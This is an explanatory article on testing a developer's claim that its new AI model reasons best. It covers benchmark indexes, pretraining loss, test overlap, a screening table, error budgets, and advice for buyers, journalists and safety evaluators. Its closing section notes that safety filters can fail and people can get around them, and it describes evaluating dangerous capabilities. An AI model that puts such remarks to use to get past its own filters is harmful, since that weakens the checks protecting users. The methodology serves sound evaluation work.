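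An index score is more useful when converted back into expected results on particular tests. Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that shows the expected score at each level of the index. A benchmark with a shallow curve can separate models over a wider range than one with a steep curve, where scores will quickly approach the maximum. If a new model scores well above the curve on mathematics and below it elsewhere, its index score doesn't describe its performance in either area very well.

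### What pretraining loss leaves out

In late 2026 the leading developers discussed a measure that needs no benchmark questions at all. Before a language model learns to follow instructions or reason at length, it learns to predict text. Its pretraining loss is its average error at this, usually calculated on text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p_i

where p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

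OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models in November and proposed using them to set shared limits on AI development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied in December with Anthropic's figures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan also lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

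Models with similar loss can differ widely in capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A report on Sina Finance adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of only 137. Ranking these models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3, the most capable of the three.

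Those capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. According to an unofficial online summary, that version relies mostly on internal benchmarks and isn't directly comparable with the public index. Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they vary with the data and with how each model divides text into tokens. To judge a new reasoning model, outsiders still need to give it problems to solve.

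### Overlap between tests

One number predicts most benchmark scores fairly well, so many benchmarks must be measuring much the same thing. Adding another similar benchmark gives the evaluator less new information than it seems to.

Suppose each test gives an imperfect estimate of reasoning ability, and the errors in any two tests have a correlation of ρ. If the errors are equally large, the average of k tests is as precise as this number of independent ones:

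k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Five tests whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 5/3, or about 1.7, independent tests. Ten would be worth only about 1.8. The errors include the effects of anything the tests share besides reasoning, such as an answer format that one developer has trained its model on more than the others have.

SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 4.0, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science all have an agent work on a computer until its result passes a set of checks, so skill with the command line raises a model's score on all four. An evaluator can check for overlap by comparing how two tests rank a dozen recent models, preferably ones of similar overall ability, since any test can separate a very weak model from a strong one. If the rankings are nearly the same, the evaluator should keep the test with more good questions or less risk of leaks.

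### Screening the candidates

In this example, a company announces a model in December 2026 as "clearly the best at reasoning". The evaluator first has to turn this into a claim specific enough to be proved false. "Reasoning" means working out the answer to an unfamiliar problem from the information given, without relying mainly on recalled facts. "Best" means better than both Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and "clearly" means by at least 5 percentage points on average over a set of tests.

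Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for making meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. The table below screens eleven candidates. The scores for HLE-Diamond, CritPt, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench 4.0 are Artificial Analysis' from late October, before either rival came out, so these tests probably leave less room for improvement now. The GDPx score is from late November. A dash means another column already rules the test out.

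| Test | Capability | Top score | Room left | Known errors | Leak risk | Size and cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science, multiple choice | Near the maximum | Almost none | – | High: public | 198 questions, cheap | Reject |
| HLE-Diamond, reasoning half | Hard academic problems | 78% | Moderate | Refined set; check a sample | Medium: public | 500 questions | Use |
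| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% | One problem | Corrected in June | Low: mostly private | 43 problems | Reject |
| FrontierMath open problems (Erdős set) | Unsolved mathematics | 3% | Nearly all | Lean checks each proof | Low until solutions appear | 68 problems, about $20,000 | Reserve |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Learning the rules of new games | 79% | Moderate | Score depends on setup | Low on hidden games | About $26,000 for GPT-6 Astra | Use |
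| SWE-bench Pro | Software repair | 80.3% | None it can measure | About 30% of tasks broken | High: public fixes | 731 tasks | Reject |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 67% | Disputed | – | Medium: public | 66 tasks | Reject |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code a project would accept | 46% | Plenty | An AI judge does part of the marking | Low: private | 132 tasks | Reject: mainly coding |
| GDPx | Difficult professional work | 19.3% | Plenty | Safety filters lower some scores | Low so far: launched in November | 206 tasks | Use in part |
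| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 72% | Moderate | Revised by its authors | Low: private | 40 questions | Use |
| Private set | The evaluator's own field | None yet | Set in advance | Two experts check each answer | Lowest | 100 problems, about 100 hours of marking | Use |

Humanity's Last Exam appears as HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version that its creators divided evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but Opus was 8 points ahead on the knowledge questions. Using the whole test to measure reasoning would have given Opus a 4-point lead that came entirely from the knowledge questions.

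Sources disagree about Terminal-Bench 4.0. Artificial Analysis thinks all nine tests in its index still have significant room for higher scores, while Kan and colleagues call this one saturated. Its top score of 67% was well below the maximum, so "stagnant" might be a better word. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first, although it was 12 points behind the leader on the overall index. Kimi may be unusually good at command-line work, but a score near 67% on 66 tasks has a standard error of up to 6 points, so chance could also have put it first. Either way, the test is weak evidence of which model reasons best.

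Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by almost 22 points on SWE-bench Pro in June, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. A gap that large may well be real, but so many tasks are broken that nobody can say how much of it comes from better programming.

The Erdős problems are too hard to serve as an ordinary test. If all three models solved none, the evaluator would have spent about $60,000 without learning which was better. The problems are still worth keeping in reserve, because chance could not explain a model solving several of them.

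GDPx is still far from saturated. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 19.3% to 16.4%, a gap of less than one standard error on 206 tasks if each is graded pass or fail. The evaluator uses Kan and colleagues' second ranking, which is closer to a test of reasoning. This ranking leaves out the three domains affected by safety filters (cybersecurity, biology and alignment) and gives partial credit in law and finance.

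### The chosen set

The evaluator now has five tests that measure different things. HLE-Diamond has many short problems with definite answers. CritPt has long calculations that models haven't seen. ARC-AGI-3 requires almost no subject knowledge, while GDPx has tasks with many steps that require a great deal of it. The private set covers reasoning that a program can't grade.

Tasks that call for judgement need their own place in the set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November report, found that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's update included judgement tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical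 arguments. A model could lead every automatically marked test and still be poor at such tasks. The private set should therefore include problems where experts judge the argument as well as the conclusion, chosen so that an older model gets about half of them right.

Before testing, the evaluator writes down these settings:

- Each model runs at maximum effort, because the claim is about the best reasoning available. The evaluator reports results at the default effort separately.
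- All models get the same scaffold and tools, with no web access and the highest token limit their developers allow.
- The evaluator uses each developer's recommended temperature and retries requests that fail for technical reasons.
- For ARC-AGI-3, only the standard setup counts.
- Refusals count as failures, and no other model may answer in place of the one being tested.

The last setting can matter more than all the others. When Fable 5.1's safety filters block a request, an evaluator can have an older Claude model answer instead. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that this happened on 195 of the 262 tasks in the SRE Bench benchmark. Fable 5.1 scored 22.9% with the older models' help and 10.7% when those tasks counted as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators of the earlier Fable 5 had to choose between measuring the model alone and measuring what a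 customer would get. A claim about a model's reasoning requires measuring the model alone.

The evaluator next decides how many runs to do. The standard errors below are rough planning figures for the difference between two models' scores, and the one for ARC-AGI-3 is a guess. The evaluator replaces them with the real ones after the test.

| Test | Runs per model | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|
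| HLE-Diamond, reasoning half | 2 | 2 points |
| GDPx, eight domains | 2 | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 1 | 5 points |
| Private set | 1 | 6 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 5 | 7 points |

Only the first two could detect a 5-point lead by themselves with any reliability, and GDPx only just. Averaging all five does better. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the average lead is

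√(2² + 3² + 5² + 6² + 7²) / 5 ≈ 2.2 points

so the 95% interval extends about 4.3 points to either side.

The evaluator could make the average more precise by giving more weight to the tests with smaller errors, but then HLE-Diamond, the only one of the five whose questions have been public for long, would count for more than half of the result. Equal weights better suit a claim about reasoning in general, even though a point isn't worth quite the same on each test. Gaining 5 points on GDPx, where the leaders score under 20%, probably takes a bigger improvement than gaining 5 in the middle of the scale.

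The results then lead to one of three verdicts:

- The claim is confirmed if the new model's average lead over each rival is at least 5 points, the 95% interval for each lead is above zero, and both leads stay positive when the evaluator drops any one of the tests.
- The claim is refuted if the whole interval for its lead over either rival is below 5 points. With a standard error of 2.2, this means an average lead of less than about 0.7.
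- Anything else is inconclusive.

If the new model were as good as a rival, it would reach a 5-point lead over that rival about 1% of the time. If it were 8 points better, it would do so about 90% of the time. If its true lead were exactly 5 points, it would reach that threshold half the time, so an inconclusive result wouldn't mean the company had exaggerated. The evaluator doesn't need a stricter threshold when there are two rivals, because the new model has to beat both.

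Suppose the new model leads Fable 5.2 by 6 points on HLE-Diamond, 10 on CritPt, 5 on GDPx and 3 on the private set, but trails it by 4 on ARC-AGI-3. The average lead is 4 points, with an interval from about 0 to 8. A launch post could truthfully list four wins out of five, but an overall lead is unconfirmed. The model is probably a little better than Fable at academic problems and may be worse at learning in an unfamiliar setting. Adding problems to the private set would help to test whether the overall lead is real, but adding a sixth test after seeing these results would not, because the evaluator could keep choosing tests until one gave the desired result.

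An outside evaluator can't run all of these tests alone, because ARC Prize controls the hidden games and Artificial Analysis keeps its CritPt questions private. The evaluator has to ask them to run the new model or wait until they do, and should check that they used the same settings for the models it is compared with. The CritPt subset slightly favours new models, because it leaves out 30 questions that seven earlier frontier models solved on every attempt and that a new model might fail.

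### A buyer with one use in mind

A buyer can choose a model without knowing which one reasons best. An accounting firm, for example, could start with an index for its own profession. Artificial Analysis publishes several such indexes, and the one for finance and accounting gives 30% of its weight to long office assignments and 25% to knowledge of business subjects. The firm would use it to pick three candidates, then run them on about 150 of its own past jobs, at the effort level it expects to pay for.

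The choice may depend on price. In October, Opus 5.5 at low effort scored 35 on the Intelligence Index at $0.98 per task, while GPT-6.1 Sol at maximum effort scored 55 at $1.27. A buyer who compared only each model's best score would have put Opus first, and might then have turned the effort down to save money. The firm should decide in advance how much better a more expensive model has to be, and count the time staff spend correcting a model's work.

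### A journalist with a day

A journalist can't run the five tests in a day but can find out whether anyone independent has. The journalist can start by reading the announcement's footnotes for the rivals, effort levels and scaffolds behind each score, then check the standard ARC-AGI-3 result and Artificial Analysis' scores on individual tests, which are more informative about reasoning than its overall index. Epoch AI publishes every answer and how the grader marked it for most of the benchmarks it runs itself, so the journalist can look at some failures. In the time left, the journalist can try 30 prompts saved from earlier work, with the models' names hidden, which would be enough to reveal a very large difference between the models.

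Online enthusiasm for a model is poor evidence that it is the best. In November some users called Gemini 4 Neon the best model in the world, but it came sixth on GDPx with 10.1%. Kan and colleagues, who were defending their own benchmark, think most of these users were judging how pleasant each model was to work with. Until there are independent results, an accurate story would say that the company calls its model the best. Once there are, a description like "ahead on three of five tests" is better than "smartest".

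### A safety evaluator who must not underestimate the model

For a safety evaluator, the more serious mistake is to conclude that a model can't do something dangerous when it can, so the evaluator reverses most of the choices above. The evaluator uses whichever setup gives the highest score, including the adapted one for ARC-AGI-3, and gives the model good tools, plenty of money and many attempts. One success counts, because an attacker may need only one. The evaluator also moves the Erdős problems from the reserve list into the main set, because a test that every model fails today is the kind most likely to show a sudden jump in ability.

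Refusals can't count as failures either. On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 left about three quarters of the tasks to older models, so its score is very weak evidence of what it could do without the filters. Filters can fail and people can get around them, so the evaluator needs a version of the model without them, which usually means an agreement with the developer. It also helps to run tests for the danger in question, such as cybersecurity and biology tests, which the reasoning comparison left out.

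A score of zero doesn't prove that an ability is absent, so the evaluator should have specialists study the failures, fix any trivial problems that stopped the model, and try again until further effort stops helping. The evaluator should also set beforehand the score that would call for new precautions. It should be below the level at which the model would be dangerous, to allow for whatever the tests missed.
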